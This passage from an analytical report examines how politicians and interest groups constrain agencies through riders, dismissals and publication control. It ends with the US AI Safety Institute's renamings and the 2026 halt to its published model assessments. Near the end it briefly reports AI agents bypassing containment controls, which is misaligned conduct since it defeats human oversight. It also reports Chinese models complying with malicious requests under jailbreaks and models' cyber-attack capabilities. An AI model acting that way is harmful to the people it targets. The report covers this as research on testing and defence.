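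These results concern parties and presidents, and do not show whether interest groups asked for the riders. In 1999 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed raising the fees that pesticide makers paid for its work on safe residue levels, so that the industry would bear the cost instead of taxpayers. Congress blocked the increase with a rider in each spending law through fiscal year 2004, then passed a statute with its own fee schedule. Pesticide makers clearly gained, but MacDonald attributes the rider to the Republican majority's disagreements with the agency and with President Clinton, which may fully explain it. Calling it capture would require evidence that the companies had sought the rider.

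A rider can also influence an agency without becoming law. In 2001 the Transportation Department planned to let Mexican trucking companies apply to operate throughout the United States. Representative Martin Sabo, a Democrat in the minority, got the House to vote to bar the department from spending money on the applications. President Bush threatened a veto, and the two sides settled on $140 million for inspection stations and on safety standards for the trucks. The final law omitted the rider, so a count of enacted riders would miss it. This case is clearer evidence of an effective threat than any of the statistics, because the department's plan was public before the House voted and changed afterward.

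The law professor Devins accepts that Congress sometimes needs riders but warns that the appropriations process doesn't let it consider a policy properly. This makes riders attractive to an interest group with one ally on the right subcommittee, since few other members will read the clause.

### Gun research at the CDC

In the early 1990s the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, paid for research on gun injuries. One such study, from 1993 and led by the physician Arthur Kellermann, found that keeping a gun at home was associated with a higher risk of homicide there. The National Rifle Association (NRA) considered the research political and pressed Congress to close the CDC's injury center.

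The center survived, but in 1996 Congress passed a rider sponsored by Representative Jay Dickey of Arkansas, who later described himself as the NRA's point person in Congress. The rider forbade the center to use its money "to advocate or promote gun control." Congress also redirected $2.6 million of the center's money, the amount the center had spent on gun research the year before, to brain injuries.

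The rider did not prohibit research. But a hostile legislator could see a study showing that guns were dangerous as promotion of gun control, and officials could not be sure which studies were allowed. The CDC largely stopped funding gun research, which went much further than the law required. By 2012 Dickey himself had called for more research, in an article he wrote with Mark Rosenberg, the center's former director. In 2018 Congress stated that the CDC could study the causes of gun violence, and it set aside money for the subject in the 2020 budget.

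The NRA sought the restriction and got it, so this comes close to capture by threat. But legislators also had their own motives. Many believed strongly in gun rights, and some thought the center's officials had become campaigners. Rosenberg had given them grounds in 1994, when he said he wanted the public to see guns as it had come to see cigarettes. A ban on advocacy was a reasonable response to that remark, but taking away the exact sum spent on research is much harder to defend that way. The CDC could also tell from the cut how it was supposed to read the rider.

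### Derivatives and the CFTC

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. In May 1998, without proposing any rule, it asked the public whether it should extend its rules to derivatives that banks sold privately instead of on an exchange. Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Securities and Exchange Commission chairman Arthur Levitt publicly objected the same day and later asked Congress to stop the CFTC.

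The large banks and the derivatives dealers' trade association also lobbied against the commission. In October, Congress added a moratorium of about six months to a spending law, although Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with enormous derivatives positions, had nearly collapsed weeks before. Brooksley Born, the CFTC's chair, left in 1999. The next year Congress passed a statute that put most of these contracts outside the commission's jurisdiction. As with the pesticide fees, the rider kept the agency from acting until Congress could write a permanent law.

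The dealers wanted the moratorium and gained from it, but their lobbying may not have been necessary, because three of the most powerful financial officials in the country already opposed the CFTC for their own reasons. They feared that merely asking the question would cast doubt on whether existing contracts were legal, and that traders who had lost money might use that doubt to escape their debts. Greenspan also believed that professional traders could look after themselves, and the agencies had been arguing for years about which of them had authority over these markets. The moratorium was a political override, but how much of it was capture depends on where the three officials got their views, which can't be determined from the lobbying in 1998.

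The CFTC writes binding rules, so it is not a technical agency in the narrow sense. But it provoked the moratorium by asking a list of questions, and a purely technical agency that did the same would have been just as vulnerable. An industry that expects unwelcome answers has good reason to act before the agency finishes its inquiry.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise its members on science and technology. To keep the office neutral, Congress placed it under a board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties. The office had no power over any company. In 1995 the new Republican majority withheld the office's budget of about $22 million a year, and it closed that September. Congress never repealed the founding statute, so the office still exists in law but has no staff.

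There is little sign that an industry campaigned for the closure. The new majority wanted to cut spending across the government and decided to start with Congress's own budget. Critics said that the office duplicated the work of others and that its studies often arrived too late to help with a vote. Some conservatives also resented its reports from the 1980s, in which it had doubted whether a defense against Soviet missiles would work. Contractors may have welcomed the closure, but it is best described as a political override whose main stated purpose was to save money.

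Congress closed the office despite its neutrality. Several Republicans, including Representative Amo Houghton of New York, tried to keep it open, but it had few supporters outside Congress and no equivalent of the Bureau of Standards' weapons program. Its work was useful mostly to committees, and members who wanted to show they were cutting spending could give up its advice without any voter noticing the loss.

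### Control of publication

If an agency's only power is to inform, an interest group is as safe when the agency can't publish as it would be if Congress had abolished the agency, even if the agency keeps its whole staff and runs every test it planned. A regulator that can't publish a report can still fine a company or refuse a license. Control of publication is close to control of the agency for a unit like the US AI Safety Institute, whose public reports stopped in 2026.

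It is also the easiest measure to take. In the override model, the committee has to consider how the floor will change its bill, and Congress has to consider a veto. A superior who approves each report has neither problem. If she wants the policy at 50, she can hold back whatever would push it above 50, and no one else can amend her decision. She may only need to delay a report by a few months with additional review, because a report that arrives after the vote or purchase it was meant to inform has lost most of its value.

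A superior can also release a report but change what it says. Between 2002 and 2004, Philip Cooney, the chief of staff of the White House environmental council, edited government reports on climate change to make the findings sound less certain. He was a lawyer who had previously led the oil industry's lobbying on climate. He resigned in June 2005, two days after The New York Times described his edits, and soon took a job at ExxonMobil. A former official had given the newspaper copies of the scientists' drafts, so outsiders could compare the versions, which is usually impossible when a report is never published.

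Outsiders will find it hard to learn much from the absence of a report. Suppose a market has 100 products and one in five is defective. A laboratory tests 50 of them and finds 10 defective, and its superior blocks those 10 reports. Buyers see 40 favorable reports and 60 products without one. Those 60 are the 10 whose reports were blocked and the 50 the laboratory never tested, about 10 of which are also defective. A product without a report therefore has a one-in-three chance of being defective, compared with one in five before any testing. Even a buyer who knew that the superior was blocking unfavorable reports would learn only that much, and most buyers would assume that the laboratory had not tested the product yet.

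Blocking reports also makes the published ones less credible. Once buyers suspect that only favorable results are published, honest companies can no longer gain much from a good result and have less reason to cooperate with the laboratory.

Superiors have legitimate reasons to review what an agency publishes. A report may contain trade secrets, explain how to carry out an attack, or be wrong, and a minister who will have to answer for it can reasonably ask to see it first. Such reviews should delay findings favorable and unfavorable to an industry about equally often, unless the unfavorable ones contain more sensitive detail. A review that mostly stops findings the industry dislikes deserves more suspicion, but outsiders can rarely check for this pattern because they would need to see the reports the superior held back.

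## Threats to an agency's leadership

A superior who has chosen an agency's head has less need to review the agency's reports. The head decides what the agency tests, whom it hires and what it publishes, so a new head can change these things without a new law or budget.

### One decision, many observers

A president or department head can often remove an official in a day without anyone's agreement, while a budget cut or a rider takes months and the agreement of both chambers. An interest group then has to persuade only the person with that power, or someone that person trusts. Franklin Roosevelt dismissed a federal trade commissioner in 1933 with a one-line letter, and Weeks asked for Astin's resignation without needing a vote in Congress.

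Finding a successor takes longer than removing an agency's leader, especially if the Senate has to confirm the replacement. The vacancy usually suits a group that wants the agency to do little, but it is a nuisance for a group that needs something from it, such as product approval.

A superior can also change whom the agency's director reports to. The director keeps her title but needs a different official's approval for projects and publications, and she may no longer be able to argue her case to the secretary in person. Outsiders may see only a revised organization chart.

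A dismissal also warns the heads of other agencies. Suppose a director would lose 12 units of utility if dismissed and 2 if she delayed a report that her superior dislikes. She will publish on time if she thinks the chance of being dismissed for it is below one in six. If a colleague's dismissal raises her estimate from 10 to 20 percent, she will delay the report. Every other director in her position will do the same, so the superior delays reports at several agencies by dismissing one person.

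### Seven agencies under Carter and Reagan

Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, compared new appointments with other ways of controlling agencies. They studied seven federal agencies in the late Carter and early Reagan years, including the Federal Trade Commission, the Food and Drug Administration and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the laws against job discrimination. They tracked a measure of each agency's output, such as the number of enforcement actions, and looked for changes after a new head arrived, the budget shifted, Congress passed a law or sent a signal, or the agency was reorganized.

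Enforcement figures fluctuate even when nothing unusual happens, so this kind of study first models the usual fluctuations and then estimates whether the level shifted after an event. For example, an agency might open about 40 cases a month, rarely fewer than 35 or more than 45, until a new head arrives, and about 25 a month afterward. If Congress cuts the budget a year later and the agency still opens about 25, the appointment probably caused the drop, and the budget cut probably had no effect.

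All seven agencies responded to politics in some way, and appointments mattered more than any other tool. In five of the seven, output shifted immediately after a change of leadership. Carpenter found that hierarchy slows an agency's response to budget signals. The quick response to new leaders fits that finding, because a new head starts at the top of the hierarchy and can tell the staff directly what to drop.

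But the study covers only one change of president. Reagan's appointees arrived within months of an election, budget cuts and a general turn against regulation, so their own effect is hard to isolate. The results also do not show who wanted the changes. Voters had just elected a president who promised less regulation, and agencies that followed his appointees may have been doing what voters wanted.

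An interest group did have a stake in one appointment from those years. The Interstate Commerce Commission had been letting new companies, many of them nonunion, into the trucking business, which hurt established truckers and the Teamsters union. According to a 1982 critique published by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, the Reagan administration backed away from this policy, although its own regulatory and transportation task forces and its transition team had all recommended continuing it. The administration began by replacing the commission's chairman, Darius Gaskins. The Teamsters had endorsed Reagan in 1980, which makes a political favor plausible but does not prove one.

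An agency's staff can sometimes resist a new head. In a 1988 study of clean-air enforcement after Reagan took office, Wood found that the Environmental Protection Agency's activity moved in the opposite direction to what the White House wanted. He concluded that politicians have limited influence over an agency that has ample resources and is strongly committed to using them. Staff at a testing laboratory have less room to resist if its head has to approve each report.

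### Appointees and empty posts

American presidents fill about 4,000 jobs with political appointees, and about 1,340 of these require Senate confirmation, according to Lewis's (2024) review of research on political appointees. Other developed democracies have between a few dozen and a few hundred appointees. Presidents tend to put fewer appointees in scientific and technical agencies, where incompetence could lead to visible failures. This caution gives technical agencies some protection, but it doesn't extend to failures that are hard to see, such as not running a test.

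Programs run by appointees receive lower management scores than comparable programs run by career officials, and the gap is largest when the appointees came from the president's campaign. Agencies with more appointees also answer requests for information more slowly and sign more expensive contracts. Lewis acknowledges that none of these measures is very good on its own, but their results are mostly consistent.

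The evidence closest to a technical agency's work comes from state budget offices, whose revenue forecasts anyone can later compare with actual revenue. Over 15 years, offices led and staffed by civil servants consistently forecast too cautiously, while offices with an appointed leader and staff who could be fired at will were consistently too optimistic. Offices that combined civil servants with employees of the, other kind made the most accurate forecasts. Fear of the governor could explain the optimism, since a high forecast lets a governor promise more spending. But appointees may also have shared the governor's hopes, so the forecasts do not show that anyone felt threatened.

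More appointees do not always give a president more control. Lewis (2009) uses the example of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which had two to three times as many appointees as other agencies of its size, partly because presidents used its jobs to reward supporters. The agency became less competent and eventually harder to control. An interest group that only wants an agency to be ineffective may not mind this, but a president should, because the president will be blamed for a botched hurricane response.

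Scholars estimate that key Senate-confirmed positions are vacant 20 to 25 percent of the time. The Center for Presidential Transition's *Recent Academic Research Confirms Detrimental Effects of Leadership Vacancies* (2024) reports that at least 30 percent of leadership jobs in the Cabinet departments lack a confirmed appointee at any given time. An acting official usually does the work. *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies* (2026) gives the legal limit on acting service as 210 days, although a pending nomination can extend it.

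Piper and Lewis (2023), in *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?*, combined data on vacancies in the first Trump administration with a 2020 survey of federal executives. Agencies whose top posts had been vacant for three or four years rated about one standard deviation lower on performance than agencies with consistent, confirmed leadership. If the ratings follow a bell curve, an agency that far below average rates lower than about five in six agencies. Piper and Lewis think this is probably because temporary leaders plan less for the long term, morale falls, and outside groups put less effort into working with the agency.

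Executives rated their own agencies, however, and some may have given low ratings because they disliked the administration. The administration may also have left posts empty at agencies that were already doing badly. Vacancies occasionally help, because they give junior officials more authority and a chance of promotion. A short vacancy at a well-run laboratory might do no harm, but several years without a confirmed head would make it hard to start a large testing program or defend one against complaints.

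### Why staff leave

Cameron and de Figueiredo (2020), in *Quitting in Protest*, modeled what happens to career staff when a president imposes policies on their agency. In their model, "zealots" care about policy and "slackers" care only about their pay. A zealot who leaves avoids taking part in the president's policy, which goes ahead either way, but she gives up the chance to shape policy under the next president.

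Suppose two zealots would each lose 3 in pay by leaving, and there is an even chance that the next president will be friendlier. Taking part in the current policy is as bad as losing 6 in pay for the moderate zealot and 7 for the extreme one. A friendlier president would give the moderate influence worth 4 to her and the extreme zealot influence worth 10 to him. The moderate expects to lose 4 by staying (6 minus half of 4), which is more than 3, so she leaves. The extreme zealot expects to lose only 2 (7 minus half of 10), so he stays, as do the slackers. After several changes of president, the agency may consist mostly of slackers and extremists.

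The evidence only partly fits the model. After the change of president in 2017, more than half of the career diplomats in the top two ranks of the Foreign Service left within a year, according to a report the paper cites. Studies of earlier changes in the president's party also found more departures, especially at the highest levels. But those studies found the most departures among officials whose views differed most from the new president's, while the model predicts that many of these officials will stay and wait for the next president. Those who leave may doubt that the next president will be better, or may have good offers elsewhere.

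A superior can cause similar losses without dismissing anyone. In August 2018, Agriculture Secretary Sonny Perdue announced that the Economic Research Service, a technical agency that studies farming and food, would leave Washington and report to the department's chief economist, who worked for him. He said the move would save money and bring staff closer to farmers. Perdue later dropped the reporting change, but the agency and another that funds agricultural research still had to move to the Kansas City area. By July 2019, only 145 of the 395 employees told to move had agreed. Some of the economists thought the department was punishing them for studies that reflected badly on its policies. Within about two years, the agencies had largely rebuilt their numbers, but with much less experienced staff.

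Losing experienced employees is easier to observe than losing applicants. The models of interest group threats predict that threats will deter able candidates, but evidence from American states that made it easier to fire their employees mostly contradicts this. Lewis found little sign that the change discouraged people from applying or made employees less willing to speak their minds. However, most of these findings come from surveys taken after the change, with no earlier data for comparison. The states also changed the rules for many employees at once, which is a weaker warning to a scientist than seeing a director lose her job over a finding.

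### Who a president may dismiss

In 1933 Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a federal trade commissioner. By law, a president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office," but Roosevelt gave no such reason. Humphrey died soon afterward, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. The Supreme Court had held in *Myers v. United States* (1926) that presidents may dismiss executive officials at will. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), it decided that this rule did not cover the Federal Trade Commission, because the commission's work was mostly like that of a court or a legislature. Congress could therefore protect the commission's members, and it gave similar protection to many other agencies, whose leaders the decision shielded for the next 91 years.

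The Court began narrowing this exception in 2010. According to Ballotpedia, rulings in 2020 and 2021 ended protection from removal for the single directors who ran the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the federal housing finance regulator. The housing regulator succeeded OFHEO, the agency that Fannie Mae had tried to punish through its budget.

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the Federal Trade Commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, members of at least eight independent agencies sued over their removal. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld Slaughter's dismissal 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overruled what remained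 of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the commission exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. He reasoned that because the Constitution gives this power to the president, the president must be able to remove the people who use it.

Roberts mainly argues that voters can't hold a president responsible for what the people who carry out the law do if he can't remove them. Weeks had made much the same point about the Bureau of Standards. Roberts also argues in the opinion that protecting an agency from the president doesn't keep politics out of it, because Congress is left with more influence there. Weingast and Moran's account of the trade commission in the 1970s supports this, since they thought the commission had closely followed its Senate subcommittee.

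The ruling does make threats easier in one respect. A group that wanted to intimidate a protected commission mostly had to work through congressional committees, but now it can also go to the president, who can remove a commissioner without anyone else's vote. Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) adds that the decision effectively ends the requirement for both parties to have seats on the commission. If a president leaves the other party's seats empty, no commissioner from that party can object publicly when the commission drops a case.

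In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the decision "grievously wrong." According to DLA Piper (2026), the dissenters thought the agencies that had lost their protection included the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the Chemical Safety Board.

The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, it voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss, stay in office while her lawsuit continued. A president still needs a stated cause to remove a governor. According to Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026), this exception rests on a long tradition of keeping monetary policy independent. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, notes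 that the administration had also failed to give Cook a chance to answer the charges against her.

*Slaughter* left open whether Congress can protect the judges of certain specialized courts, such as the Tax Court, and members of bodies that have no executive power. The last category could matter to technical agencies. The opinion cites an older case that separated the power to sue from powers of "an investigative and informative nature," which may simply help Congress do its work. The Chemical Safety Board investigates industrial accidents and recommends changes but can't fine anyone, so it might still qualify for protection despite the dissenters' fears. To qualify, though, a body would probably have to stay entirely outside the president's control, and most federal laboratories and statistical offices belong to departments.

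*Humphrey's Executor* never covered technical agencies such as NIST and the Bureau of Labor Statistics. By its own terms, it applied only to agencies with "no place in the executive department," and NIST is part of the Commerce Department, while the Bureau is part of the Labor Department. The law gives the labor statistics commissioner a four-year term "unless sooner removed." The directors whom the US AI Safety Institute lost in 2026 had even less protection from removal, because no statute had created their post.

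Civil service law protects career staff, making them slow and difficult to fire. In his first term, Trump tried to turn an estimated 50,000 career positions into political ones, and he revived the plan on his first day back in office in 2025. Under the plan, a scientist in one of those positions could lose her job almost as easily as her director.

### Two dismissals in 2025

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviews mergers and enforces competition law. On January 21, 2025, its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, stepped down under pressure from the government before his term ended. Ministers temporarily replaced him with Doug Gurr, who had run Amazon's British business until 2020. A minister can legally remove a CMA chair only on grounds such as incapacity or misbehavior, but because Bokkerink resigned, nobody had to show that any such grounds applied.

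Companies had complained about Britain's Competition and Markets Authority for years, most loudly after it blocked Microsoft's purchase of the game maker Activision Blizzard in April 2023. It approved a revised deal that October. The Labour government elected in 2024 had promised economic growth, and in October 2024 Prime Minister Keir Starmer told investors that he would make regulators take growth as seriously as the investors did. When Doug Gurr replaced Marcus Bokkerink as the authority's chair on an interim basis, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds said he wanted "pro-business decisions" from regulators. Chancellor Rachel Reeves said Bokkerink had recognized it was time to make way for someone who shared the government's approach.

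The CMA then became easier for merging companies to deal with. It cut its target for clearing simple mergers from 35 working days to 25, and became more willing to approve deals based on promises about a company's future conduct. But it continued to regulate large technology companies. In October 2025 it used new powers to bring Google's search business, and Apple's and Google's mobile platforms, under special supervision. That July, an inquiry group had recommended that it consider doing the same to Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing.

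The dismissal may have mattered less than the months of pressure before it. The CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, kept her job. She had announced in November 2024, only weeks after Starmer's speech, that the authority would reconsider how it dealt with mergers. This looks like anticipatory compliance, but the CMA had faced criticism over the Activision case for more than a year and may have decided that some of it was fair.

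Businesses wanted a more lenient regulator and to some extent got one. However, there is no public evidence that any company asked for Bokkerink's removal, and a government elected on a promise of growth had its own reasons to remove him. Gurr's career at Amazon is weak evidence either way, because it shows what kind of chair ministers wanted but not who asked for him. Amazon also did not obviously gain more than other companies.

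The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, by contrast, does not regulate anyone. On August 1, 2025, it reported that the economy had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also lowered its estimates for May from 144,000 to 19,000 and for June from 147,000 to 14,000. The bureau regularly revises its figures because many employers answer its survey late, though these revisions were unusually large. Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He claimed, without offering evidence, that the figures had been rigged to make him and other Republicans look bad. The commissioner does not calculate the figures and sees them only once they are finished. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same job in his first term, called the dismissal groundless.

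No industry appears to have wanted the commissioner dismissed. Banks, employers and unions all use the figures, and a company that distrusted them would gain little from a new commissioner. The figures embarrassed Trump himself. The dismissal is best described as an attempted political override, because the bureau did not withdraw or change the July report.

McEntarfer's deputy, William Wiatrowski, took over, and the bureau continued to publish bad news. In September it reported only 22,000 new jobs for August and revised its June figure to a loss of 13,000. A few days later it estimated that about 911,000 fewer people had been employed in March 2025 than it had reported. Trump's first choice as the new commissioner, E. J. Antoni of the conservative Heritage Foundation, had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report. The White House withdrew his nomination at the end of September, after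 some Republican senators expressed doubts. In January 2026 Trump chose Brett Matsumoto, an economist from the bureau.

The bureau's routines probably helped its staff resist pressure. It announces the date of the jobs report in advance and explains its methods, so a missing or altered figure would attract attention immediately. The CMA has much more discretion over which mergers to examine and what to demand of the companies, and it can become more lenient without breaking any published rule. A laboratory that chooses which products to test and when to report on them has similar discretion, so replacing its director could change its work much more than McEntarfer's dismissal changed the jobs figures.

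## The US AI Safety Institute and its successors, 2023 to 2026

The US AI Safety Institute is a small laboratory with that kind of discretion. It tests advanced AI models and publishes on no fixed schedule. It was called the AI Safety Institute (AISI) until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In 2025 and 2026 its political superiors repeatedly changed its mandate and leadership. They also proposed to more than double its budget.

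### An institute without a statute

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave NIST several jobs, including writing guidelines for testing advanced models. The Commerce Department set up the institute inside NIST the next month, without an act of Congress.

The institute had no power to make companies submit models for testing, so it relied on voluntary agreements. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. That autumn it worked with its British counterpart, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), to test OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The two institutes published their results, and UK AISI dates the o1 report to December 18, 2024. Because the companies took part by choice, the institute had a reason to stay on good terms with them even before politicians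 took much interest in it.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The institute survived because the order had not created it by name and the department chose to keep it. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February. She had come from the Biden White House, so her departure after a change of president was not unusual in itself.

In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had changed its instructions to the outside scientists who worked with the institute. The new instructions no longer mentioned "AI safety," "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills NIST wanted from them, and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias." Wired based this on an updated agreement that NIST had sent to members of the institute's research consortium.

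The work continued under the new vocabulary. NIST later announced a consortium that would focus on AI innovation and adoption, with six task groups on measurement and evaluation. By October 2026 it also had a Task Group 8, which studies what AI agents can do and how to monitor and contain them. These are safety questions, though they are not labeled that way. A bigger worry in 2025 was whether NIST would have enough people left to do the work. CIO Dive noted that June that the agency had lost key staff and faced proposed budget cuts.

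### New names and new tasks

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first renaming on June 3, 2025. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised to free innovators from such standards. The institute had never regulated anyone, and its guidelines were voluntary. FedScoop wrote that the institute's main role looked much the same, since it would still evaluate AI systems and serve as the industry's main government contact.

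The emphasis did shift toward national security and foreign competition. The Commerce Department told the institute to look for hidden vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments." The second task is closer to trade diplomacy than to measurement, and it makes the institute partly an advocate for the companies whose products it tests.

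The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 added to the institute's tasks, asking it to work with AI developers to evaluate advanced systems for national security risks. The plan also called for research on whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points or censored their answers, with results published where appropriate. NIST was to remove references to misinformation, diversity programs and climate change from its guidance on AI risk, and to add AI failures to the government's existing procedures for computer security incidents.

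The institute published its first evaluation of Chinese models that September, covering three from DeepSeek. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models in the study. In April 2026 the institute evaluated a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The institute also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, evaluate AI products before federal agencies use them. By that spring the institute had more work than in 2024, and its superiors had assigned most of the additional work.

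The second renaming, in the autumn of 2026, was part of a government-wide change in terminology. Trump had begun calling AI "super intelligence" in September. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, an executive order then directed agencies to use the term in official communications and non-statutory documents. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a general web page on the technology, also had its new title by September 30.

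The institute's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists almost the same tasks as the department did in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI." They still include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." These lists alone would suggest that the institute's mandate did not change in 2026.

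### The order to stop publishing

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks AI companies to let the government test their most advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. Participation is voluntary. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* says an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

A week later, The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that administration officials had told the institute to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. The story, which Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, identifies one of the officials as Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who works in the White House, not the Commerce Department. He and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent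 had wanted model evaluations to give more weight to security. Some of their colleagues complained that the executive order gave a new group work the institute was already doing.

Earlier, in May, the institute had announced that it would work with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. According to the same unnamed sources, White House officials told it to take the announcement down while they finished the executive order. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also reports that the Commerce Department removed the section on these agreements in May without explaining why. Neither account suggests that the companies withdrew from the agreements.

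The evidence for the announcement's disappearance is stronger than the evidence for the order to stop publishing. Anyone who had seen the announcement could check that it was gone, but the order is known only from press reports, and much of the later coverage repeats the Journal's. The White House did not deny the order. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

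The institute continued to test models and work with other agencies, but its findings seem to have had little influence. That summer the administration used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. According to Transformer, the institute seems to have tested Anthropic's model just days before the model went offline, but was only peripherally involved in either decision. The two companies' safety documents for these models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by the American one. The American institute may have reported problems privately, though, so their absence from the documents is better evidence about its visibility than about the quality of its work.

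The new testing arrangement is also largely secret. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, citing Axios, reports that the White House met its deadline for writing a framework but did not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. On August 3, five Democratic senators asked for an unclassified explanation of how the administration decides to limit access to models. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. In early November, Cairncross's office told the group it would not hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

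The institute also has new competition. In September Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and they agreed to work with independent auditors. Logan Koepke, of the technology nonprofit Upturn, told the Associated Press that the mission of government testing is unclear if companies are also supposed to evaluate themselves or hire someone to do it. A company can dismiss an auditor or limit what the auditor sees. The institute also depends on voluntary access, but the companies do not fund it.

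### What the institute published after June 2026

The halt was not complete. On July 17, less than six weeks after the Journal's report, the institute released an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. The full 21-page report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), is dated July 8, nine days before its release.

NIST's summary, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), describes the model as probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking ability was close to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The institute measures differences in ability on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves half of a set of similar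 tasks, a model 400 points ahead should solve about 91 percent of them.

The institute found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, and that they blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than those of the American models in the comparison. But GLM-5.2 seemed harder to manipulate than other Chinese open-weight models. The institute added that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

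A second report, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), followed on July 23, one week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model and shortly before it planned to make the weights public. The timing made the report very useful, because defenders could read it before attackers had their own copy of the model.

One of the tests was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one attempt out of ten. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11, and the best American models averaged step 28.5. In another test, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The most capable models took full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards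 to measure their full ability, so the public versions would refuse more of this work. They also warned that the simulated network had no defenders, which made it easier to attack than a real one.

The two institutes updated the Kimi K3 report on August 12. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) says that members of Congress began asking that month why the institute had stopped making its reports public. The institute had released two reports in one week of July, so the members either meant something narrower than a total stop or did not know about the new reports.

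Both reports were about Chinese models, while the executive order of June 2 mainly concerned testing American models before release. Officials may have lifted the halt in July, made exceptions for these two reports, or meant it to cover only American models from the start. None has publicly said which. The institute had published mostly on Chinese models since its first renaming, and its joint reports on o1 and Claude date from 2024, so the June order did not interrupt a regular series of reports on American companies. It may have prevented one, especially after the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, but no one outside the government knows what the institute was about to release.

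The institute also published guidance on October 16 with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The guidance recommends ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents, during training or testing, do something nobody told them to do, such as bypassing their containment controls. For example, it advises developers to watch for unexpected activity, confirm that an agent is contained before letting it resume work, and report incidents to the government. The guidance draws on the institute's experience testing advanced models but contains no test results for any product.

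Three weeks later, on November 8, the Associated Press reported that the institute had "stopped publishing its research." That claim is too broad, given the October guidance, but it seems accurate for test results. NIST's news pages list no model assessment after that of Kimi K3, and in late November the institute's home page still featured the July report on GLM-5.2 as news.

NIST itself kept publishing on AI throughout. In July it started a program that tests models on data their developers have not seen, and in August it released a draft guide to using AI for cybersecurity reporting. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST then released a road map for handling AI incidents, based on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The restriction therefore seems to have applied only to one small unit's findings about particular models.

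### Two departures and an acting director

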